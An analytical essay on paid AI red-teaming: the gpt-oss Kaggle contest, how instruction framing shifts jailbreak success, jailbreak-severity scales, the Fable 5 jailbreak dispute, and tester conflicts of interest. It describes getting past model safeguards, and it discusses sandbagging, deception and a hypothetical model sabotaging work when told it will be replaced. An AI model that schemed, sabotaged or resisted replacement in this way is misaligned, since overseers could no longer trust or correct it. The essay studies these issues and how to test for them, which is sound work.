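OpenAI launched a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, when it released its two gpt-oss models. It offered ten prizes of $50,000 for previously unreported flaws in the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. Teams had three weeks to submit up to five findings each and could use any method that did not change the model.

The contest page, *Red-Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025), listed nine topics, most of them tendencies. These included deception, sabotage, hidden motives, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how success is measured) and sandbagging (hiding abilities during a test). Only the topic of unsafe tool use specified that an innocent prompt should trigger the behaviour.

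The judges came from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The rules required them to score each finding from 0 to 10 on severity, breadth (how many people the harm could reach), novelty, reproducibility and methodological insight. No score measured how often the model misbehaved unprovoked, so a team could do well with a severe failure that took an elaborate story to produce.

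The reproducibility score gave limited protection against flukes. A finding could earn 5 of the 10 points if a script produced the same result every time. Language models usually pick words partly at random, starting from a number called a seed, and someone running an open-weight model on their own computer can fix that number. If they fix the seed that produced one bad run in 200, that run will repeat exactly. Getting all 10 points was harder, because the script had to show the problem across variations. Teams that measured carefully could also score better on method, but the rules did not require anyone to report how often a problem occurred.

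The contest drew more than 5,900 participants, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from the Munich Center for Machine Learning. They submitted more than 600 entries, of which fewer than one in 60 won a prize. One winner was Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software. Its entry covered both the model and the agent systems that people build on top of it.

Several other entries that did well were about safeguards, even though most of the listed topics were tendencies. The Munich team reached the top 20 with a study of ways around the model's safety reasoning. Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes the closing workshop, where fifteen teams presented. Durner's favourite project combined a jailbreak with measurements of the model's internal activity that helped explain why the jailbreak worked. It also worked on o4-mini,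 another OpenAI model. Durner's own entry, which won an honourable mention, also presented ways around safeguards, but the jury singled out its work on "evaluation-aware sandbagging", according to Durner's *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*.

These few entries cannot show what the judges preferred overall. But the contest scored jailbreaks and tendencies on the same criteria, which suit jailbreaks much better. A severe, new and repeatable jailbreak is worth knowing about however hard the tester had to push, while a case of sandbagging that meets the same criteria might be a serious warning about the model or might mainly reflect the prompt.

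### What the buyer tells testers to look for

The company that pays for a test can also influence the result through its instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured this influence. It first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions differed widely in length, how precisely they named a risk, and whether they gave examples.

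One experiment used five sets of instructions that real organisations had written for human testers. An AI model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An AI attacker used each version to write 100 attacks and tried them on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another AI model judged whether the attacks had worked.

Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). The effect of detail depended on the harm and the model. On GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, but about 5% when they were more specific, apparently because the model refused the more specific requests.

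Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and changing the target model changed them by a factor of about 1.31. If the success rate started at 17%, those factors would raise it to about 20% and 21%. A company that tests two models with different instructions could therefore mistake the effect of the instructions for a difference between the models.

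The experiment had no human testers and did not vary payment, which limits what it can show about paid outsiders. An experienced tester might ignore poor instructions, while someone hoping for $50,000 might copy the examples even more closely than an AI attacker would. The results for examples and definitions are less certain than the others because they came from comparing only five original sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways. Still, Feffer and colleagues found the same main patterns when a leading commercial model was the attacker and when it was the target.

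The experiment measured attacks on safeguards, but instructions probably matter at least as much when testers search for tendencies. A contest that lists deception and sabotage as topics will receive reports of both, and the number of reports will depend partly on the list. If the instructions never mentioned a certain harm, a lack of reports about it should give the company little reassurance. Feffer and colleagues recommend that organisations publish their instructions along with their results, or at least describe the instructions if the exact wording would help attackers.

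### The dispute over scheming

Researchers who study AI tendencies have had a similar argument about their own experiments. Many of these experiments test for scheming, in which a model secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this work to 1970s attempts to find out whether apes could learn human language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing, and that people studying scheming should avoid the same mistakes.

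Research on sign language in apes is a good comparison for paid contests. A chimpanzee that makes two apt signs in a row makes a good story, but readers can't tell whether it means anything unless they know how many inapt pairs the animal made and whether the trainer was prompting it. A prize for the most striking example of AI deception encourages people to submit that example without saying how many other attempts failed or how they prompted the model.

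A defender of these demonstrations could reply that they are meant to show that a model can scheme, not to measure how often it does. One clear case is enough for that, and engineers can use it to build monitoring that would catch scheming. Millions of people use these models, so some will accidentally create situations that look contrived in a laboratory. A company also has a practical reason to look for deceptive behaviour, because Clymer and colleagues' argument for trusting safeguards assumes that the model behaves in tests as it will in use, and somebody has to check that assumption.

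This is a good reason to pay for provoked examples, but it doesn't justify treating them as evidence of what the model usually does. How good a reason it is also depends on how closely the provocation resembles something that will happen outside the laboratory. O'Connor made a similar point about stings when she noted that the government's letters to Jacobson imitated the advertising of real sellers. Developers should worry if a model sabotages its work after reading an ordinary email about its replacement, even if a tester wrote the email, but they should worry much less if it does so only after pages of instructions to play a villain.

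### Removing the inducement

A company could test a reported tendency by running the task again without the inducement. It would need to separate the tester's encouragement to misbehave from the situation that gives the model a reason to do so. Suppose a tester reports that a model sabotages its work when it learns that another model will replace it. The company runs three versions of the task 400 times each and gets these results:

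| Version of the task | Runs with sabotage | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted, with the tester's encouragement and the news of the replacement | 240 of 400 | 60% |
| Encouragement removed, news of the replacement kept | 12 of 400 | 3% |
| Both removed | 4 of 400 | 1% |

Most of the original 60% came from the tester's encouragement. The 1% in the last row is probably ordinary error that looks like sabotage, since the model had no apparent reason to sabotage anything. The difference between the second and third rows, two percentage points, is the best estimate of the model's tendency to sabotage, and the company should pay for that finding. The price should also depend on the harm, because a two-point tendency to sabotage may matter more than a twenty-point tendency to flatter.

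The company has to make new runs for this, because counting the run that the tester submitted would bring back the selection problem. With 400 runs of each version, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.1 to 3.9 points, so the tendency might be almost nothing. With 4,000 runs of each and the same rates, the interval shrinks to about 1.4 to 2.6 points, but that many runs could be expensive for a task that takes an agent several hours.

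The hardest part is deciding what counts as encouragement. The justices in *Jacobson* read the same letters and disagreed about whether they had pressured the defendant. An instruction to finish a job no matter what might encourage a model to cheat, but real customers write such things. The objective test offers a reasonable rule, which is to keep any encouragement that ordinary users often write and remove the rest. AI companies can check what users write in their usage records. If only an attacker would write the encouragement, the tester may still have found a useful jailbreak, and the company can judge it as one.

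A low rate of misbehaviour without the encouragement is not always reassuring, because some models behave better when they recognise a test. The company also has an incentive to remove too much from the prompt, since a lower rate reduces the payment and makes its model look better. Before the contest opens, it should therefore publish its rule for what it will remove, and it should let an outside judge settle disputes.

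## Judging how much a reported jailbreak matters

Two parties can agree that a jailbreak works and still disagree about how much harm it could do. In June 2026, such a disagreement took Anthropic's most powerful public model, Claude Fable 5, offline for more than two weeks. The US government treated a report about the model as a national security problem, while Anthropic thought the report described something weaker models could already do. They had no agreed way to measure the danger, so Anthropic later proposed one.

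### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with the strictest safeguards the company had ever used, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic said that its own staff and outside testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single-message conversations within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic evidently did not count this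 jailbreak as universal, because on 30 June it still said that nobody had found one.

Soon after the release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 on subjects including hacking and explosives. Anthropic disputed this, saying that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. In the company's view, Pliny had persuaded the model not to refuse, which does not switch off the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses.

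A report from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, had much greater consequences. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. That June, Kahn reported in Fortune that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had discussed the finding with the White House by phone. Kahn could not establish why Amazon had tested the model or when it first told Anthropic.

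On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer whose script contacted Fable 5 once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time that day. According to CNAS, the US government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

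The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets of safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

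### Two readings of the Amazon report

The administration said the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS reports that the Commerce Department issued its directive after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access to the model. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. They had some grounds for caution, since Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities. If those safeguards had failed, waiting for better evidence would have given attackers more time to use the model.

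Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The demonstration the company had seen involved a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later ran the same tests on other models, and several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, at least eight, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one flaw.

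Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She said she was not paid, according to an article in The Atlantic that Willison quotes. She thought Fable 5 had done routine defensive work, and that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence. She and about 100 other security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to withdraw the controls. They argued that models of this class are good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws.

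Politics made the technical dispute harder to settle. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement may have inflamed the situation. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accepted that some AI models might need export controls, but asked whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic had influenced this decision.

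Later events supported parts of both readings. Anthropic blocked the technique Amazon had reported, which Moussouris had thought could not usefully be done, but the fix had roughly the drawbacks she had predicted. The government was right that someone had got past a safeguard, but Anthropic says this safeguard was part of its "safety margin", the range of probably harmless requests it blocks as a precaution.

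Anthropic's tests on other models are the best evidence that the finding was minor, but they don't show what the same technique would have produced from Fable 5 on harder problems. The vulnerabilities in Amazon's report were simple, so it is not surprising that weaker models found them too. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but its published comparison covers only those vulnerabilities.

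A better test would use vulnerabilities that are very hard to find. Suppose testers prepare 100 of them and a jailbroken Fable 5 finds 40. If other public models find 35 of those 40 without a jailbreak, the uplift is five vulnerabilities. If they find only three, the uplift is 37, and the government's alarm looks much more reasonable. Readers couldn't tell these cases apart from a news report that gave only the total of 40.

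### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic outlined a way to grade jailbreaks. After Fable 5 returned, it published a longer draft developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes.

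| Axis | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would be severe |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
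| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain, or uplift, depends on what the model adds to an attacker's knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. A jailbreak that only an expert prompter can use may still produce something no hacker could get elsewhere. Anthropic lowers the capability gain score if the model produces many outputs and an expert has to pick out the few that work, because the attacker is then supplying much of the expertise.

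The grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which can be raised but not lowered. Anthropic gives several reasons for raising it. One is that the output is dangerous by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable. Others are that no fix is likely soon, or that the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another.

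A finding that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's finding belongs at this level. Moussouris's claim that nobody could usefully fix it would otherwise be a reason to raise the level, but a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities is not very urgent, even if it can't be fixed.

### The Log4Shell example

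Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a real flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record their activity. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. Anthropic imagines someone using a jailbroken AI model to find the flaw at different times.

In the 2021 versions of the story, no other tool or model can find Log4Shell, so the jailbreak gives the attacker a new capability and gets a high severity rating. Log4Shell would also meet one of Anthropic's reasons for raising the final level, because it was a critical, previously unknown flaw in software used worldwide.

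In the present-day version, the model finds the same flaw, but every vulnerability scanner now detects it, so an attacker could find it without the AI model. The capability gain is zero, so the grader stops there and records CJS-0. The model has done essentially the same thing each time, and the severity has changed only because the other available tools have improved.

This is a sensible way to measure what one jailbreak adds today, but the baseline will keep moving. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, points out in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that a capability that is advanced today may later become commonplace defensive practice.

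But comparing each model only with its competitors can hide a gradual increase in danger. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, each slightly better at hacking than the last. Jailbreaking any one of them would give attackers only slightly more help than the model before it, but the tenth might be far more dangerous than anything available when the first came out. A company can guard against this by also comparing its model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available two years earlier. That comparison would show how much an ordinary attacker's abilities had grown, though not how much a new jailbreak adds.

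### Other scales, and adoption since July

CNAS published a proposal four days before Anthropic's outline. It also has four axes, and two of them, universality and diffusion, are close to Anthropic's breadth and discoverability. A third, "unlocks", covers how dangerous the content is and whether people could already get it elsewhere. The fourth, depth, has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft. It separates jailbreaks that work for one message from those that last through a long conversation or a long task by an AI agent. The distinction is useful for hacking, where an attack may take hundreds of steps.

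0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a scale that a bounty programme already uses. Its formula gives 40% of the weight to the number of AI models and companies that a jailbreak affects, 30% to how well it works across different subjects, and 30% to how dangerous the outputs are. The formula has no separate term for uplift. A jailbreak that worked on every model and every subject could score 7 out of 10 with a zero for dangerousness. However, 0DIN also requires the model's response to score at least 70% on a test before it accepts a submission.

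0DIN gives a higher score to a jailbreak that works on every company's models, but on Anthropic's scale, an ability that all those models share may count as no gain.

Support for a common standard has grown since the summer. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) welcomed Anthropic's scale in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* and asked other developers to join the work and extend it beyond hacking. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are close to Anthropic's first three axes. The proposal's general form comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10.

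### Using the scale to set rewards

Anthropic designed its scale to help companies and governments decide how urgently to respond, and it is not currently used to set rewards. The HackerOne channel for Fable 5 jailbreaks is unpaid, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. But a company that wants to pay in proportion to severity could use the scale to avoid paying for alarming screenshots of information that is already in a library. Testers would then have a reason to check what other models can do before submitting, which might reduce the number of weak reports.

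The main difficulty is that the company that pays also does the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers already have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Paying by severity would give them a second reason. The floor does not prevent this, since a company can reach a lower level by giving lower scores on the four axes before adding them up. Anthropic may well have been right that Amazon's finding was minor, but an outsider could reasonably give that judgement less weight because it came from Anthropic.

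Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in how jailbreaks are graded. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to AI companies. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and companies have disputed the severity of its findings. People who find jailbreaks benefit when graders rate their findings as more serious, which is a good reason to give neither testers nor companies the final word. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that companies publish their grading rules in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them, and let testers appeal to an independent expert. Eventually they want an independent organisation to grade the reports and pay bounties from money that AI companies contribute. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce reported jailbreaks and try them on other companies' models.

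Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available when it assesses the jailbreak, so a delay in grading could reduce a reward based on the scale. Suppose a tester reports a serious jailbreak on 1 March, a rival releases a public model with the same abilities on 15 March, and Anthropic grades the report on 1 April. The capability gain is now zero, so the reward would be zero too. Anthropic would have had a month's warning of a serious weakness and saved money by grading the report late. A fair programme would fix the baseline on the day the report arrives, even if engineers use a later baseline to decide how quickly to respond.

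The company also has to decide whether its rivals' jailbroken models belong in the baseline. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. An attacker who can get dangerous help from Gemini at that price has less need to break Fable 5, so counting that help is realistic. But if every company does this, one developer's weak safeguards reduce the rewards for finding weaknesses in other companies' models. A jailbreak that worked on all the leading models could score zero at each company because the others had the same weakness. For setting rewards, it would be better to count only what other models will do without a jailbreak. Anthropic made that comparison in its statement of 12 June, which said that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities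 without a bypass.

A low score can also understate how much a finding reveals about the safeguards. A universal jailbreak of a model that knows little about hacking is CJS-0, even if the same classifiers will soon guard a much stronger model. A programme that tests safeguards should therefore score the jailbreak as if those safeguards already guarded the strongest model due to use them.

### Whether discreet testers would earn less

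Discoverability is a sensible measure of urgency. Attackers can already use a jailbreak that is on social media, whereas engineers have time to fix one that only a trusted tester knows about. But basing pay on discoverability would penalise the behaviour that companies most want from testers.

Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, and a jailbreak scores 3 on every axis except the one for how public it is. Its total is 9 if a trusted tester keeps it confidential and 13 if somebody posts it online. If those four points raise it one level, and the company pays three times as much for each higher level, a tester who keeps quiet might get $10,000 for a jailbreak that would earn $30,000 if it were public. A stranger might also earn more than a long-standing tester for the same report, because the company would have less reason to trust the stranger to keep it confidential.

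Paying more for jailbreaks with higher scores would not necessarily encourage testers to publish them. The private bounties forbid disclosure, so a tester who posted a jailbreak would normally lose the whole reward. Someone might leak one anonymously before the company finished grading, but that would be a large risk to take for a higher score. The payments would more likely change what testers look for. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero for discoverability, so testers would earn more per hour by collecting easy jailbreaks than by searching for difficult ones.

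Attackers are more likely to find easy jailbreaks independently, so fixing these prevents more harm, which is an argument for paying more for them. But they also take little effort to find, so a company can get plenty of reports about them with modest rewards. Hardly anyone will spend three months looking for a difficult jailbreak unless the reward covers three months' work, and a well-funded group of attackers might do that work for its own reasons.

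Security teams commonly use CVSS to rate the severity of ordinary software flaws and a separate system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, to estimate how likely attackers are to use a flaw soon. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recommends that people who score jailbreaks learn from both. An AI company could similarly base the reward on capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization, and use discoverability only to decide how fast to act. A tester who kept a severe jailbreak secret would then get the full reward, and the company could still deal first with a jailbreak already on social media.

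## Testers who serve more than one party

James "Whitey" Bulger led a criminal gang in Boston while he was an informant for the FBI. John Connolly, the agent who recruited him, had known him since childhood. According to the public radio site LAist, Connolly did not expect Bulger to betray his own Irish mob but persuaded him to inform on its Italian rivals. Foley, an investigator whose work suffered from Connolly's leaks, told the television network A&E that Bulger gave the FBI information when he wanted to remove competitors. The arrests that helped the FBI therefore also helped Bulger's gang.

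Connolly also passed information to Bulger. Tom Davis, who chaired the House Committee on Government Reform, said in 2003 that these illegal leaks had repeatedly let Bulger avoid arrest. In December 1994 Connolly warned Bulger that an indictment was coming, and Bulger fled and stayed free for 16 years. Prosecutors later charged Bulger with 19 murders committed while he was an informant. In 2002 a jury convicted Connolly of racketeering, obstruction of justice and making false statements, but acquitted him of leaking the names of people cooperating with the authorities who were later killed. In 2008 a Florida jury convicted him of second-degree murder over a different killing by the gang.

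The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reports in *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance with the Attorney General's Investigative Guidelines* (2005) that a federal judge heard evidence that Connolly and his supervisor, John Morris, had grown close to Bulger and his partner, Stephen Flemmi. According to this evidence, the agents filed false reports of information from the two men, ignored signs that they were extorting people, and gave them confidential police information. The judge also found that a senior manager in Boston had considered only how productive an informant was, and not the crimes the informant might be committing. The FBI measured productivity by counting things like indictments, convictions and search warrants, so a productive informant also made his handler look good.

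Few people outside the FBI could check on any of this. The head of its Boston office did not tell the local US Attorney that Bulger and Flemmi were informants until January 1995, the day before Flemmi's indictment. Jeremiah O'Sullivan, an earlier US Attorney, testified that trying to intervene in the FBI's handling of informants "would have precipitated World War III", according to the House Committee on Government Reform's *Everything Secret Degenerates* (2004). The committee heard evidence that federal officials had obstructed or compromised major investigations in at least seven states to protect informants.

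An AI company is unlikely to hire anyone like Bulger, but a long contract can create milder versions of the same problems. A tester who works with a company for years learns which subjects it worries about, which weaknesses its engineers have not fixed, and how its monitoring responds to an attack. The company has to share some of this to get useful work. Someone who submits a single bounty report learns much less, perhaps only whether the company paid. The staff who manage testers may also come to depend on them. If a team's reputation rests on finding serious weaknesses, and one tester finds most of them, the team's manager has a reason to overlook it when that tester breaks the rules. The company can reduce this risk by having someone outside the team read the logs of the tester's activity.

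### Selling the same finding twice

A tester who sells a jailbreak to a company still knows how it works and can sell it again, post it online or use it. A non-disclosure agreement forbids this, but it protects the company only if the tester is likely to face consequences for breaking it.

Let R be the reward and S the value to the tester of a second sale or of publicity. Let p be the chance that the company finds out, and F what the tester loses if it does. An honest tester earns R. One who also sells the jailbreak elsewhere earns, on average,

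R + S − pF.

The second sale is profitable when S is greater than pF. The reward, R, does not affect this because the tester collects it either way. A company that doubles its reward may therefore get more reports without making any of its testers more discreet.

The reward helps deter a second sale if the company can take it back or has withheld part of it. Suppose a tester who is caught would lose a $50,000 reward and $50,000 of future work, and the chance of being caught is 10%. The expected penalty is $10,000, so a second sale worth $20,000 is tempting. To remove the temptation through the reward alone, the company would have to raise it to $150,000. Doubling the chance of catching the tester to 20% would have the same effect.

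A tester who sells a jailbreak to someone else is hard to catch. If the jailbreak appears on a forum a month later, the tester can say that another person found it independently, and this may be true. Getting caught also matters less to an anonymous bounty hunter who never plans to return than to someone who lives on contracts and could lose a career. Long relationships therefore give testers a stronger reason to be honest, although they also give them more to sell.

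A higher reward works better when the other buyer demands exclusivity, because the tester then has to choose between that buyer and the company, which can win by paying more.

S also depends on how quickly the developer fixes the jailbreak. Everyone who uses a model on the developer's servers gets the fix at once, so a jailbreak can lose its value overnight. Flaws in phone software often last longer because people put off installing updates. In the hypothetical system that Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer retrains its models on newly reported jailbreaks every 24 hours, which would leave a second buyer about a day to use one. But some jailbreaks take much longer to fix, and a developer cannot fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

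Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer should buy jailbreaks on black markets once the price falls below what a novice attacker might pay. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The purchase would give engineers something to fix, and a low price, such as $200, would be evidence that the safeguards are not much of an obstacle. But the seller would still have a copy and could keep selling it until the developer fixed the flaw.

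### Other buyers

Software flaws already have a second market, in which exploit brokers buy unknown flaws and code that exploits them, then resell them, mainly to governments. In 2019 the broker Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. In 2023 Operation Zero, a Russian broker, offered up to $20 million for tools to hack iPhones and Android phones. By comparison, the maximum that Pogorelec reported for a flaw in OpenAI's software is $172,000.

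There is little public evidence that brokers offer millions for jailbreaks. A spy agency that can break into phones can read a particular person's messages, which it may have no other way to do. A jailbreak only gives it help from an AI model, and many governments could get similar help from an open-weight model or one of their own. Criminals have fewer alternatives, so they may value a jailbreak more, particularly one that unlocks a model with unusual hacking skills. S is therefore probably small for most jailbreaks today, but it could rise if the best public models moved further ahead of open-weight ones.

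Some companies openly buy jailbreaks to build a business on them. 0DIN, for example, pays researchers for jailbreaks and sells testing based on its catalogue of them. Hall (2026) writes in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 0DIN tries the whole catalogue on each new model. By 0DIN's count, 130 of its jailbreaks worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because Anthropic shut off Fable 5 before 0DIN finished testing it.

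Hall reasonably takes the falling numbers as evidence that Anthropic's models are getting harder to jailbreak, but doesn't say how large the catalogue is or how serious the answers produced by the 11 jailbreaks were. Developers have also had more time to train their models against old jailbreaks than against new ones, so the counts are better evidence about attackers who copy known techniques than about those who invent their own.

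Selling this kind of test is legitimate, because a business that uses an AI model to serve its customers has good reason to want it. But 0DIN's interests differ from Anthropic's, since Anthropic would like every jailbreak in the catalogue to stop working, and a catalogue of jailbreaks that no longer worked would be hard to sell. Hall's post is also partly an advertisement for 0DIN's product, with an invitation to request a trial. Hall attributes the shutdown of Fable 5 to the jailbreak Pliny the Liberator posted, although Amazon's report appears to have mattered much more.

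Some testers value publicity more than money. Pliny turned down an Anthropic bounty because the company would not make the data open. Pliny had refused to agree to secrecy, so this was not a breach of trust, but it is a problem for any programme that relies on secrecy. If a well-known jailbreaker publishes a technique instead of selling it, the company learns about it at the same time as everyone else, and a larger reward may not persuade that person to sell.

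Other testers work for the company's competitors. Amazon, for example, sells Anthropic's AI models and also develops its own. A competitor has the skill to find serious weaknesses and a strong reason to look for them. Engineers can rerun a jailbreak to check that it works, so the competitor's motive matters mainly in how it describes the danger and whom it decides to tell.

Specialist firms that test models for several developers have a similar conflict, since what they learn at one company may be useful to another. Sharing it can be good for safety. If a technique breaks every company's model, all of them need to know, and a tester who works for all of them is well placed to notice. Telling a government agency about a severe weakness may also be responsible. The danger is greatest when the company doesn't know who else is getting the information, because it then can't judge the tester's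 advice or decide what to withhold.

### Breaches of trust in the security trade

In June 2022, a customer of the bounty platform HackerOne received a threatening message about a security flaw that closely resembled one a researcher had already reported through the platform. HackerOne investigated and found that one of its employees had been reading researchers' reports and submitting the same flaws to customers under another name to collect extra rewards. HackerOne fired the employee, who had contacted seven customers in less than three months.

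The scheme failed because the employee sold the flaws to companies that already had them. Customers are used to receiving duplicate reports, so the fraud was exposed only because a customer became suspicious. If the employee had sold the reports to a broker instead, no customer would have received a duplicate. AI companies now run jailbreak programmes through HackerOne, so they have to trust its staff as well as the testers.

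A much more serious case involved Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Its general manager, Peter Williams, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing trade secrets. Over about three years, he took at least eight components of hacking tools from the company's secure network and sold them to a Russian broker that promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Williams was a senior employee in a business that depends on secrecy, and he had far more to lose than most bounty hunters. In the formula, F was enormous, but S was also large, and he presumably thought p was small.

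The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral, a security company, is harder to judge. In October 2026, only months after four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency founded the company, Cathedral revealed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through other companies' business software and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). Cathedral was working under Anthropic's programme for outside security researchers.

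Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said it had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that Anthropic also said Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum.

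Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Washington Post. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Post's story. Cathedral's finding was therefore probably real and useful, whatever the company's motives. Anthropic had its own reasons to play it down. Outsiders cannot yet tell which rules, if any, Cathedral broke.

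But Anthropic was only one of several audiences for the report. Three federal agencies had recently hired Cathedral for cybersecurity work, and the report was circulating inside the government, according to 凤凰网. Investors had valued the company at $1.4 billion. If publicity from the intrusion raised that valuation by 1%, the gain would be $14 million, about 80 times the most OpenAI pays for a software flaw. Cathedral could also gain from making its discovery sound as alarming as possible, because frightened agencies and companies are likely to buy more security.

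On 2 November, a week after the story broke, OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help to test its defences. Cathedral's researchers were to use OpenAI's models and work alongside its staff. There is no public evidence that Cathedral gave OpenAI any information about Anthropic, or that the contract was a reward for the intrusion. OpenAI may simply have wanted to hire people who had shown they could break into an AI company. Still, a small firm that has seen some of Anthropic's internal messages is now working on the security of Anthropic's main competitor. Other firms can also see that a well-publicised attack on one AI company may help them win contracts from its rivals.

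All of these cases concern software flaws or company systems, and no case of a paid tester secretly reselling an AI jailbreak appears to have become public. One incident involving Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected users, comes somewhat closer. According to Tom's Hardware, outsiders gained access to it with the help of information from a hack of Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. That was a leak from a supplier, and nobody has shown that a tester sold anything.

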